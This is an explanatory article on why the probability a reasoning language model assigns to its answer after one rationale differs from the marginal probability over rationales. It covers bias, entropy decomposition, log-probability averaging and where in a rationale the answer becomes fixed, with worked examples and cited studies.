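# Why a model's answer probabilities are biased after it has written a rationale, and how averaging over rationales corrects them

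## Which probability does an evaluator read when a model reasons before it answers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one. Researchers who evaluate such models can therefore record how probable an answer was as well as which answer came out. This is simple when the model answers at once. Most leading models, however, now write a passage of reasoning before they answer, called a rationale (also a chain of thought, reasoning trace or reasoning path). A second run on the same question can produce different reasoning and a different answer. "The probability of the answer" then has three possible meanings, and an evaluator who uses one when they need another can be badly wrong about the model.

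### Tokens, sampling and rationales

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these next-token probabilities add up to one. The sampling procedure draws a token at random in proportion to them, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. For example, a passage of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

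Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives an inconveniently small number, so software usually reports their logarithms, which can be added instead. A log-probability of 0 means certainty. The natural logarithm of 0.98 is about −0.02, and that of 0.02 is about −3.9. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, developers can request the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. This is normally enough to recover the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the answer's position in a multiple-choice question.

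Two settings change how the software draws tokens. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software divides the log-probabilities by the temperature, then converts them back to probabilities that sum to one. Two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. The second setting, top_p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. Both settings affect which rationales the model writes and therefore how often it gives each answer, so a claim about that frequency holds only for particular settings.

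A reasoning model works in two stages, as *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. It first samples the rationale, token by token, until it produces a special marker that ends the thinking. It then samples the answer in the same way, given both the question and the rationale. The rationale is usually much longer than the answer and can run to thousands of tokens, as *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that the small open model Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on, produced 11,394 tokens on average on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

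### Three probabilities of the same answer

Let x stand for the question, z for a rationale and y for an answer.

The direct probability, p(y|x), is the probability the model gives y when asked x with no rationale in between.

The conditional probability p(y|x,z) is the probability the model gives answer y after question x and one particular rationale z. An evaluator who lets a model reason once and then inspects the probability of the answer token reads this number.

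The marginal probability, P(y), is the probability that the whole process of reasoning and then answering ends in y. The chance that the model writes a given z and then answers y is p(z|x) times p(y|x,z). Adding up that product over every possible rationale gives

P(y) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

The marginal probability of an answer is the average of its conditional probability given each rationale, weighted by how likely the model is to write that rationale.

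A small invented example shows how far apart the three can lie. Take a question with two options, A and B. In 70% of runs the model writes a rationale that concludes A, and then gives A a probability of 0.98. In the other 30% it writes a rationale that concludes B, and then gives A a probability of 0.02. The marginal probability of A is

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.686 + 0.006 = 0.692.

Of 1,000 runs, about 692 would end in A, including 686 that argued for A and 6 that argued for B but answered A anyway. Another 14 would argue for A but answer B, which is why the marginal probability of A is slightly below 0.70. An evaluator who looks at any one run sees a probability for A of either 0.98 or 0.02, never one near 0.69.

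The extreme conditional probabilities in the example are realistic. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of models that judge evidence, the verdict token just repeated the conclusion the model had already committed to in its written reasoning.

Suppose the direct probability of A in the example is 0.60. It need not equal the marginal probability, because the answer follows the question immediately when we measure the direct probability, whereas a rationale always comes between them for the marginal. The model computes a separate next-token distribution for each text that precedes the answer, and nothing in its construction forces the direct probability to equal the average of the probabilities after the rationales. The direct probability of A could also have been 0.30 or 0.95. This doesn't violate the rule that averaging a conditional probability over the condition returns the unconditional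 one, because that rule holds within a single joint distribution, and the two procedures don't share one.

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the marginal with a capital P and warn that it differs from the "non-thinking probability". Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, also give the marginal its own symbol to distinguish it from the result of querying the model directly. In their survey *Why Reasoning Matters?*, however, Bi, Liang and colleagues (2025) use P(A|Q) both for what a conventional model predicts outright and for the sum over reasoning paths, which makes it easy to treat the two as interchangeable.

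Experiments that switch reasoning on and off give good reason not to substitute a model's direct answer probability for its marginal probability over rationales. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares model judges, which assess the quality of other texts, with and without thinking. On the reasoning portion of its test set, both modes were right on 79.85% of items and both were wrong on 1.86%. Only the thinking mode was right on 16.58%, and only the non-thinking mode on 1.72%. If both modes had drawn their answers from the same distribution, these two kinds of disagreement would have been about equally common. On ordinary chat items, both modes were right 93.43% of the time. The gap between the direct and marginal probabilities therefore depends on the question, so an evaluator cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

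Qwen3-8B shows a similar gap on AIME24, where it scored 63% with thinking and 24% without. But *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* also reports that the model still wrote 4,062 tokens on average in its "no-think" mode, and on one problem inserted phrases such as "wait" before its final answer. A model can leave its reasoning block empty and still reason in the visible reply, so turning the thinking mode off doesn't guarantee a direct probability. The evaluator has to make sure that the answer token comes straight after the question.

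### The rationale as a hidden variable

The formula for the marginal treats the rationale as a hidden, or latent, variable, meaning one that influences the outcome but is averaged out of the final quantity. A rationale is hidden in this sense even when the user can read it. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) set out this view early on. It proposed a common framework for a growing collection of prompting techniques, treating them all as probabilistic programs, which are programs whose variables take random values. Unusually, the values here are strings of text. Chain-of-thought prompting became a program with a question, a "thought" and an answer, and the distribution over answers was a sum over all possible thoughts.

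Dohan and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can compute this sum in practice. The number of possible rationales grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token texts. Nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, but excluding those still leaves too many. With just two plausible continuations at each of 100 positions, there would be more than 10^30 rationales to add up, and real ones are often far longer.

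The usual approach in 2022 was to search for a single highly probable thought and use it in place of the whole sum. Bi and colleagues describe ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning similarly, saying that the model samples one path and the answer's probability given that path approximates the marginal. They consider this useful for many tasks, provided the model can produce one coherent path with the right structure. That defence is fair when the aim is to get a correct answer, but weak when the aim is to find out how often the model would give each answer. In the running example, the approximation replaces 0.692 with 0.98 or 0.02. Dohan and colleagues already mentioned an alternative, self-consistency, which samples several rationales and returns the most common answer.

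Researchers have since applied the hidden-variable view well beyond prompting. Zhou and colleagues use it to train models. They aim to raise the marginal probability of a correct answer, but they cannot compute that probability, so they maximise a lower bound on it. Kim and colleagues build on the hidden-variable view to locate faulty steps in a rationale. For models that take images as well as text, *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) samples several rationales with their answers, estimates a marginal likelihood for each answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate. This estimate is normalised for text length, so it can rank answers but does not measure how often the model gives them.

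Richardson, Feng and colleagues, in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs* (2026), call this approach the "latent-trace model", credit it in part to Dohan and colleagues, and develop a small programming language around it. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the idea as an analogy for models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks p(y|x,z), the distribution over final answers, with the rationale z cut off at successive points. It reports large differences in how models reach an answer, even among rationales that end at the same one.

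### What evaluators want the number for

One use is to check calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are right. The result of the check depends on which probability the evaluator uses. In the running example, a single run would be recorded at 0.98, even though the rationales in three runs out of ten support the opposite answer.

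Evaluators also want graded scores from model judges. A judge that scores an essay from 1 to 9 outputs one digit, but its probabilities may be split, say, 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8. The average, 7.4, can separate two essays that would both receive a 7. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average with the single most likely judgment in 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set, and found the average more accurate in 92. This advantage depends on the probabilities being spread out, and they were less spread out when the judge wrote an explanation before scoring.

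Safety researchers want to know how often a model shows a behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour, and estimate it as the fraction of many sampled outputs that do. A rare behaviour can easily be missed in a single output but can still matter once millions of people use the model. When a model reasons, each sampled output includes a new rationale, so the elicitation probability is a marginal probability, with "shows the behaviour" in place of the answer y.

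Real models sometimes vary this much from run to run. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to invite a job candidate to an interview, running it 100 times on each prompt. On eight prompts where the decision varied, the model invited the candidate in 46.3% of runs on average. A single run on such a prompt reveals almost nothing about how often the model would invite the candidate. The researchers chose this model and these prompts because the answers varied, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. They argue more broadly that a reasoning model defines a distribution over many rationales, and that studying just one is inadequate for understanding what drives the model's decisions.

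An evaluator's access to a model determines which of the three probabilities they can obtain. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, they can read the direct and conditional probabilities and estimate the marginal by repeated sampling. Commercial models are more restrictive. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide to its current models, lists log-probabilities, temperature and top_p as unsupported whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow developers to turn reasoning off. An evaluator of those two models therefore cannot read the direct or conditional probability through the interface, and has to estimate the marginal by running the same question many times and counting the answers.

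## In what sense is the probability after one rationale biased?

With an open-weight model, an evaluator can generate a single rationale and read the probability of an answer after it. This takes far less compute than running the question hundreds of times and counting the answers. The reading is often close to 0 or 1 even when the marginal probability is not near either. In statistics, an estimate is biased only if its average over many repetitions differs from the target, so a reading can be far off every time and still be unbiased. Whether this reading is biased depends on how the evaluator picks the answer, how they combine readings, and where the rationale came from.

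### When the evaluator fixes the answer in advance

Suppose the evaluator decides before the run to record the probability of A, whatever the model goes on to write. The model then draws a rationale from p(z|x) in the ordinary way. Averaged over all the rationales it might draw, the reading is

E_z[p(A|x,z)] = Σ_z p(z|x) p(A|x,z) = P(A).

E_z means the average over rationales, and the sum is the definition of the marginal, so the reading is an unbiased estimate of the marginal probability from one sampled rationale. In the running example, the reading is 0.98 in 70% of runs, which is 0.288 too high, and 0.02 in the other 30%, which is 0.672 too low. Weighted by how often they occur, the two errors both have magnitude 0.2016, so they cancel.

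*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) builds a training method on this identity. Normally the model writes a rationale and an answer, and earns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct. In this method the model writes only the rationale. The software then appends the known correct answer and uses the model's probability for that answer given the rationale as the reward. The average reward is the same, and the paper proves that the training signal is never noisier, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model draws. In the running example the noise falls only slightly, because nearly all of it comes from the choice of rationale. The standard deviation of the reading is 0.44, against 0.46 for recording a 1 when the run ends in A and a 0 otherwise.

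The probability after one rationale is thus almost useless for a single question, but the errors average out well over many questions. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) points out that one sampled rationale per question is enough to estimate a model's success rate over a test set.

The result holds for one exact string of text. If a grader accepts both "8/5" and "1.6", the probability of "8/5" is an unbiased estimate of how often the model writes "8/5", but it underestimates how often the model gives that value. The rationale and answer must also be joined carefully, because the same characters can split into different tokens depending on the text around them. Zhou and colleagues cut the text just before the last bracket of the tag that introduces the answer, so that the tokens they score match the ones the model would have produced.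 Multiple-choice letters avoid most of these difficulties.

Unbiasedness also extends to unfinished rationales. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* defines the probability of an answer after a partial rationale as an average over every way the model might continue. This equals the marginal probability before the first token and the conditional probability after the last. Each new token can raise or lower this probability, but the average of its next value over the possible next tokens equals its current value. Statisticians call such a sequence a martingale.

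*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same property in the views that models express and found that it often fails. A judge model scored how strongly the text supported a position at the start and end of the reasoning, and the researchers checked whether the starting score predicted the change. It usually did on forecasting questions, contested value questions and reviews of academic papers, and models tended to strengthen the view they began with. This is compatible with the martingale result, because a judge's score of a text is a different quantity from the probability that the run ends in a given answer. But an evaluator who replaces p(y|x,z) with the confidence a model expresses in words loses the guarantee of unbiasedness.

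### Scoring the answer the rationale led to

Most measurements of confidence do not fix the answer in advance. The evaluator lets the model answer and then looks up the probability of whatever it gave. The rationale now influences both the choice of answer and the probability of that answer, and the errors no longer cancel. The running example has four kinds of run:

| Rationale argues for | Answer given | Share of runs | Conditional probability of that answer | Marginal probability of that answer |
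|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.686 | 0.98 | 0.692 |
| A | B | 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.308 |
| B | B | 0.294 | 0.98 | 0.308 |
| B | A | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.692 |
| Average over runs | | | 0.961 | 0.574 |

The averages follow from a short calculation. After rationale z, the model gives answer y with probability p(y|x,z), and the evaluator then records that same number. The expected reading is therefore the sum of the squared probabilities, averaged over rationales:

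E_z[Σ_y p(y|x,z)²] = 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961.

By the same reasoning, the marginal probability of the answer given is on average

Σ_y P(y)² = 0.692² + 0.308² = 0.574.

The gap is 0.387. Since P(y) is the mean of p(y|x,z), each answer contributes the mean of a square minus the square of a mean, which is the definition of a variance:

E_z[Σ_y p(y|x,z)²] − Σ_y P(y)² = Σ_y Var_z[p(y|x,z)].

In the example, the variance is 0.194 for both A and B. The spread between rationales, which made the fixed-answer reading noisy, here causes an upward bias of 0.387. The bias vanishes only if every rationale leaves the model with the same answer probabilities. It can also be much larger than in the example. If a model gives ten answers equally often and each rationale makes it certain of one answer, the evaluator always reads 1 for an answer whose marginal probability is 0.1.

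The overstatement is largest for rare answers. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, showed that the expected reading among runs that end in a particular answer y is P(y) plus the variance divided by P(y). For A this is 0.972, against a marginal probability of 0.692. For B it is 0.936 against 0.308, an overstatement of 0.63. Almost every run that ends in B followed a rationale that supported B, so the minority answer looks nearly as probable as the majority one. Multiplying each expected reading by P(y) and adding the results gives 0.961 again.

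If an evaluator scores the most probable answer instead of the one the model sampled, the measured probability is always 0.98, but the marginal probability of that answer averages 0.577.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) scored answers in this way for models that take images as well as text. A model's confidence in its predicted answer rose after it had written a rationale, whether or not the answer was correct. The paper attributes the high probabilities to commitment to the rationale. It measures the rise from the answer's score without any reasoning, which corresponds to the direct probability, so the rise need not equal the gap calculated here.

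Evaluation software can make it easy to confuse an unbiased estimate with a biased one. A results file may list the probability of the reference answer beside the probability of the model's own answer, both computed by the same function from the same rationale. Averaged over questions, the reference-answer probabilities estimate the corresponding marginal correctly, but the own-answer probabilities overstate it.

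### Averaging the entropies of single rationales

Evaluators often want one number for how undecided a model is, and the usual choice is entropy:

H = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y).

Entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. In the running example, the entropy after either kind of rationale is 0.14 bits, so averaging it over a thousand rationales still gives 0.14 bits, but the entropy of the marginal distribution is 0.89 bits.

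An exact identity accounts for the difference:

H(Y) = E_z[H(Y|z)] + I(Y;Z),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the marginal distribution and H(Y|z) is the entropy of the answer after rationale z. I(Y;Z) is the mutual information between answer and rationale, meaning how much knowing the rationale reduces uncertainty about the answer. Here 0.89 = 0.14 + 0.75. About 84% of the model's uncertainty is about which rationale it will write, and an average of per-rationale entropies leaves all of that out. The remedy is to average the probabilities first and take the entropy afterwards.

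*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* uses the exponential of the entropy (with natural logarithms) as the effective number of answers still in contention, which is easier to picture than the entropy itself. In the example, this number is 1.10 after a typical rationale and 1.85 for the marginal distribution.

The identity is standard in work on ensembles, groups of separately trained models that answer the same question. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) estimates the mutual information as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. For language models, *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes the mutual information as disagreement among the models, and the rest as the average uncertainty of each one. The same arithmetic works with rationales in place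 of ensemble members, but their disagreement may not mean the same thing. Researchers often take disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of what the models have not learned. Rationales all come from one model with fixed parameters, and they can disagree because the sampling temperature is high.

Large mutual information may be desirable when the goal is a good answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses it to define how useful a rationale is, since a useful rationale narrows down the answer. In practice, the paper tracks entropy step by step, starting from the question alone. That starting value is the entropy of the direct distribution, but the identity requires the entropy of the marginal distribution. The measured drop may therefore differ from the mutual information and can be negative.

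*ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which adds retrieved text to a model's reasoning, reports an entropy that covers only part of the model's uncertainty. Its evaluation held one rationale fixed, drew several final answers after it and computed their entropy. On harder problems from the MATH-500 test set, the method lowered this entropy from 1.51 to 0.96 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. The model was therefore more certain of its answer after a given rationale, but this entropy doesn't measure whether fresh rationales would agree with each other more often. The starting value of 1.51 nats corresponds to about 4.5 equally likely answers, so rationales don't always leave a model as certain as in the running example.

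High entropy over the tokens of a rationale doesn't show how much the answers will vary between rationales, because some of that entropy can come from connectives such as "wait" and from formatting. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separated this uncertainty from uncertainty about substance. In models trained heavily on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of token positions. Two rationales can differ in all their connectives and still reach the same answer, although in one distilled model the choice of connective carried information about the next substantive token.

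### Averaging log-probabilities

Because software usually reports log-probabilities, an evaluator with several rationales may average those and convert the result back at the end. For A in the running example the average is

0.70 × ln 0.98 + 0.30 × ln 0.02 = −1.188,

which converts back to a probability of 0.30. The marginal probability is 0.692, and its logarithm is −0.368. The error is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its curve bends downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. They are equal only if every rationale gives the answer the same probability.

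This bias lowers the estimate, even for an answer fixed in advance. For B, the averaged logarithms give 0.064 instead of 0.308. The two estimates add up to only 0.37, and rescaling them to add up to 1 doesn't correct them, since A then gets 0.83, which is too high.

Very small probabilities cause most of the error in the estimate from averaged logarithms. Suppose the probability of A after rationales that argue for B were 0.0002 instead of 0.02. The marginal probability of A would fall only from 0.692 to 0.686, but the estimate from averaged logarithms would fall from 0.30 to 0.08.

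Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, give the exact size of the gap. It depends on the posterior distribution over rationales, which is how common each rationale is among runs that end in y:

p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / P(y).

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the ordinary distribution of rationales to this posterior. The KL divergence between distributions p and q is the average of ln(p/q) when drawing from p, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Rearranging the formula for the posterior gives p(z|x)/p(z|x,y) = P(y)/p(y|x,z). Taking logarithms and averaging over rationales then yields

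ln P(y) − E_z[ln p(y|x,z)] = KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x,y)).

In the running example, rationales that argue for A make up 70% of all rationales but 99.1% of those in runs that end in A. For rationales that argue for B the shares are 30% and 0.9%. The divergence is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.991) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.0087) = 0.82 nats,

which is the difference between −0.368 and −1.188. The gap is large when the runs that end in an answer rest on very different rationales from the ones the model usually writes.

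Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this effect by computing the average log-probability per token of the correct answers to MATH problems, first with one rationale per problem and then by averaging the probabilities over 32 rationales before taking the logarithm. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to raise the probability of the correct answer, they got −1.97 with one rationale and −1.32 with 32. The second figure is still slightly too low on average, because the logarithm of a finite-sample average is also biased downwards. When they trained the same model to raise the log-probability instead, the figures were −0.79 and −0.68. The gap is smaller because this training heavily penalises the near-zero probabilities that cause it.

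Researchers disagree about how much this matters for training. Tang and colleagues optimise the average logarithm as a lower bound on the log of the marginal, but got better results when they averaged the probabilities of four rationales before taking the logarithm. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no strong difference between the two versions when the trained models decoded greedily, and judged the extra complexity unjustified. A lower bound can be a useful training objective, but an evaluator needs to estimate the marginal accurately, and 0.30 is a wrong estimate of 0.692. The evaluator should therefore convert each log-probability to a probability before averaging.

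### Rationales that are not fair draws

So far every rationale has come from p(z|x), the distribution the model itself follows under the settings of interest. If the rationales come from some other distribution q(z), the average reading is

Σ_z q(z) p(y|x,z),

which is the marginal probability for a different process. Tang and colleagues make this explicit for a case in which one model writes the rationale and another answers: the pair has its own marginal distribution over answers. The bias can go in either direction, and collecting more rationales only brings the estimate closer to the wrong number.

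Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, is the most common example. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) depicts the greedy rationale as a single path through a branching graph of the rationales a model might write. Repeating the run normally reproduces the same path, so the evaluator sees no variation. That path may not lead to the majority answer. Suppose that, in the running example, all the rationales for B open with the same word, which has probability 0.30, while the rationales for A are split evenly among four other opening words, each with probability 0.175. Greedy decoding picks the opening word for B, and the evaluator then measures a probability of 0.02 for A, although the model answers A in 69% of sampled runs.

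In measurements by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on log-probabilities solved 56.8% of MATH problems with greedy decoding and 44.2% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. After ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers, the same model scored 55.9% and 55.4%. The paper describes the two settings as ways of generating the answer once the rationale is given, so these differences don't show how greedy decoding affects the rationale. They do show that a greedy success rate can't be used in place of a sampled one.

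Hand-picking rationales has a similar effect. An evaluator who discards confused or faulty rationales before reading the probabilities may discard mostly those that argue for B. The probability of A after the remaining rationales is then 0.98.

The selection is strongest when the model is given the answer before it writes the rationale. Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions that a small Qwen model had failed in all eight attempts, gave it the correct answer to each, and asked it to write reasoning that led there. For more than half the questions, a GPT-5 judge rated the result as logically coherent and free of signs that the model had seen the answer. Such a rationale can look natural even if the model would hardly ever write it unprompted. In theory, conditioning on the answer multiplies the probability of each rationale by p(y|x,z)/P(y), which favours rationales that make the answer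 likely. In the running example, this would raise the average reading for B from 0.308 to 0.936, the same as among runs that ended in B. A prompt that reveals the answer only approximates this reweighting, so the figure in a real experiment could differ.

If the rationales came from another model, an evaluator can in principle correct for this by weighting each answer probability by p(z|x)/q(z), provided q could have produced every rationale that matters. These weights are very unstable for long rationales. If the other model gives each token a probability 1% lower than the model under study does, the weight for a 1,000-token rationale is (1/0.99)^1000, or about 23,000. In their work on variational reasoning, Zhou and colleagues replaced the ratio with its geometric mean per token, which reduces the noise but introduces another bias. That may be acceptable for training, but for measurement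 it is usually safer to draw new rationales from the model under study.

### Bias is different from being wrong

The target in all these calculations is P(y), the frequency with which the model gives the answer y, whether or not y is true. If a model makes the same mistake in every run with complete certainty, the conditional and marginal probabilities of its answer are both 1, so the probability after one rationale is unbiased even though the answer is wrong.

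The distinction matters because some researchers set out to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates uncertainty over the answers to a question, before the model has followed any particular rationale, from uncertainty about whether an answer is reliable given its rationale. A probability of 0.98 after one rationale could be well calibrated and still be a poor estimate of a marginal probability of 0.692.

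A measurement from one rationale can help predict whether the answer is correct. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) appended a short cue to finished rationales on five mathematics benchmarks and had the model state its answer again. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct rationales but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. A scorer that combined this check with token probabilities from the same run ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than agreement among eight full runs did. However, the researchers had trained the scorer on answers already marked right or wrong, so its success doesn't show that the raw probability is reliable.

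## Why does a rationale push the answer's probability towards certainty?

In the running example, the model answers A in 69% of runs, yet after any finished rationale the probability of A is either 0.98 or 0.02. These extremes arise because the model computes each new token's probability from the tokens already in the context, and the calculation is the same whether an earlier token had a 30% or a 99% chance of being sampled.

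Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, recorded a clear case in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model was answering a multiple-choice physics question and was about to state an acceleration. The next digit had a 54% chance of being 9 and a 29% chance of being 8, and the two digits led to different options. Once the model had written 9.8 m/s², the matching option's probability was close to 100%, even though the 9 had only had a 54% chance of being chosen.

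The text after such a draw usually builds on it, and by the end the rationale has normally stated or strongly implied an answer. In training text, an answer nearly always agrees with the conclusion just above it, so the model gives the agreeing token almost all the probability. That probability measures how well the answer fits this one rationale and doesn't take into account the others the model might have written.

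A model can still need the reasoning to reach its answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When stopped after the first step, the models gave the correct answer in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right, so they needed the later steps. But when the same models were given a finished chain of reasoning that stated an answer, they tended to copy that answer rather than retrace the steps. A model can therefore compute an answer while it writes the rationale and then just copy it at the end.

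### Answer likelihood and agreement in vision-language models

*The Cost of Reasoning* calls this mechanism implicit answer conditioning and tests it in the most detail. The researchers used four models that take images as well as text (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters), each with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons without being prompted. The questions came from OK-VQA, which asks about photographs and requires outside knowledge; MathVista, which has mathematical problems with figures; MMMU-Pro-Vision, which has expert-level questions; and Oxford-IIIT Pet, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog.

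The confidence scores compared include answer likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens in one run, and agreement, which is the share of ten runs that give the most common answer.

They judged each score by its prediction rejection ratio. To calculate it, a model's answers are discarded one by one, starting with the least confident, and the error rate is plotted as a curve. With a good score, the wrong answers go early. The ratio is the area between this curve and the curve for discarding at random, divided by the same area for a perfect ordering, which removes every wrong answer before any right one. A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative ratio is worse than chance. Only the order of the answers matters, so raising every answer's score equally would not change the ratio. A fall in the ratio means that the score has become worse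 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The table shows the ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B, without and with the prompt to reason.

| Dataset | Likelihood, no reasoning | Likelihood, reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
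| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.525 | 0.264 |

On MathVista, reasoning raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% but halved the ratio for likelihood. With reasoning, likelihood got worse in all 16 combinations of prompted model and dataset, while agreement improved in 12. The contrast on MathVista was sharpest for the model trained to reason, with ratios of 0.011 for likelihood and 0.767 for agreement. Reasoning also changed which score was usually best calibrated, from likelihood in 13 of 16 combinations to agreement in 13 of 16.

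Agreement uses ten runs instead of one, but that alone doesn't explain its lead. Averaging the negative log-likelihoods of the ten sampled answers uses the same runs but ignores whether the answers match, and it scored only 0.279 on MathVista with reasoning.

The four combinations in which agreement got worse were all on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which was included as a task where reasoning helps little. For Qwen3-VL-8B, asking the model whether its answer was correct ranked the answers better there (0.314) than agreement did. The result depends partly on the metric, since the rank correlation between agreement and correctness rose for two of the four models on this dataset. Likelihood also scored higher than agreement in some cases on other datasets. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.394 for likelihood and 0.346 for agreement on OK-VQA, and on MMMU-Pro-Vision the Thinking model scored 0.556 for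 averaged log-likelihoods and 0.455 for agreement.

These figures show that reasoning makes the likelihood a poorer guide to correctness. To test whether the conclusion written in the rationale was responsible, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its predicted answer while reasoning. They masked every exact mention in the rationale, kept the answer itself unchanged, and recomputed its likelihood. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On these questions, the explicit mentions account for nearly all of the drop in the ratio.

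The same procedure recovered much less on MathVista, where it raised the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. Random masking there lowered the ratio to −0.032, so removing tokens from a calculation probably damages the calculation too. The experiment cannot measure how much of the remaining loss comes from conclusions that the rationale implies but does not state.

Other observations support the mechanism. On OK-VQA, the more often a rationale from Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned the final answer, the higher the likelihood of that answer, even among wrong answers. Agreement hardly varied with the number of mentions. With correctness controlled for, longer rationales went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the inflation. However, hard questions tend to produce long rationales, so this comparison doesn't show what extra text would do on a given question. In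 a more extreme test on 200 MathVista questions, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation, with its earlier answers still in view. After one round, the model was almost certain of its answer, although it was not becoming more accurate.

### Where in a rationale the answer becomes fixed

If early draws decide the answer, it should be possible to find them. The standard method is to cut a rationale off at some point and sample many continuations from there. The share of continuations that end in each answer estimates that answer's probability at that point.

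Bigelow and colleagues did this at every token of a response, and for each alternative token that had at least a 5% chance of appearing. This took about a million tokens per question, so they studied only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote the name Mia Sara in a false statement and nearly all the probability moved to her. The model's confidence in its final answer rose from about 40% at the first token to about 100% at the last.

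A statistical test detected at least one such abrupt jump in 63% of responses on a letter-joining task and 43% on general-knowledge questions, but in none on a simple coin-flip task. Some jumps occurred at trivial tokens. In one arithmetic problem, for example, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

Rationales from newer models also contain decisive passages. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided rationales for AIME 2024 problems into 20 chunks and sampled 128 continuations at each boundary. Among correct rationales for problems the model did not always solve, 36% to 62%, depending on the model, contained a chunk that raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 40 percentage points. Some decisive chunks were lucky guesses rather than insights, on the researchers' interpretation. In 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's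 correct rationales, the chance of success stayed below 5% almost to the end, compared with 0% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers also found that a model can settle on a wrong answer early and keep it.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* applied the method to 16 open-weight models on four datasets, with 16 continuations at every 16th token. It defines the commitment point as the point after which one answer's probability stays at or above 0.8. For a given model and dataset, this point's position had a standard deviation of about a third of the rationale's length, so no cut at a fixed fraction of the length, such as halfway, would come before the answer is settled in most rationales. Instruction tuning moved the point earlier, and a higher temperature moved it later.

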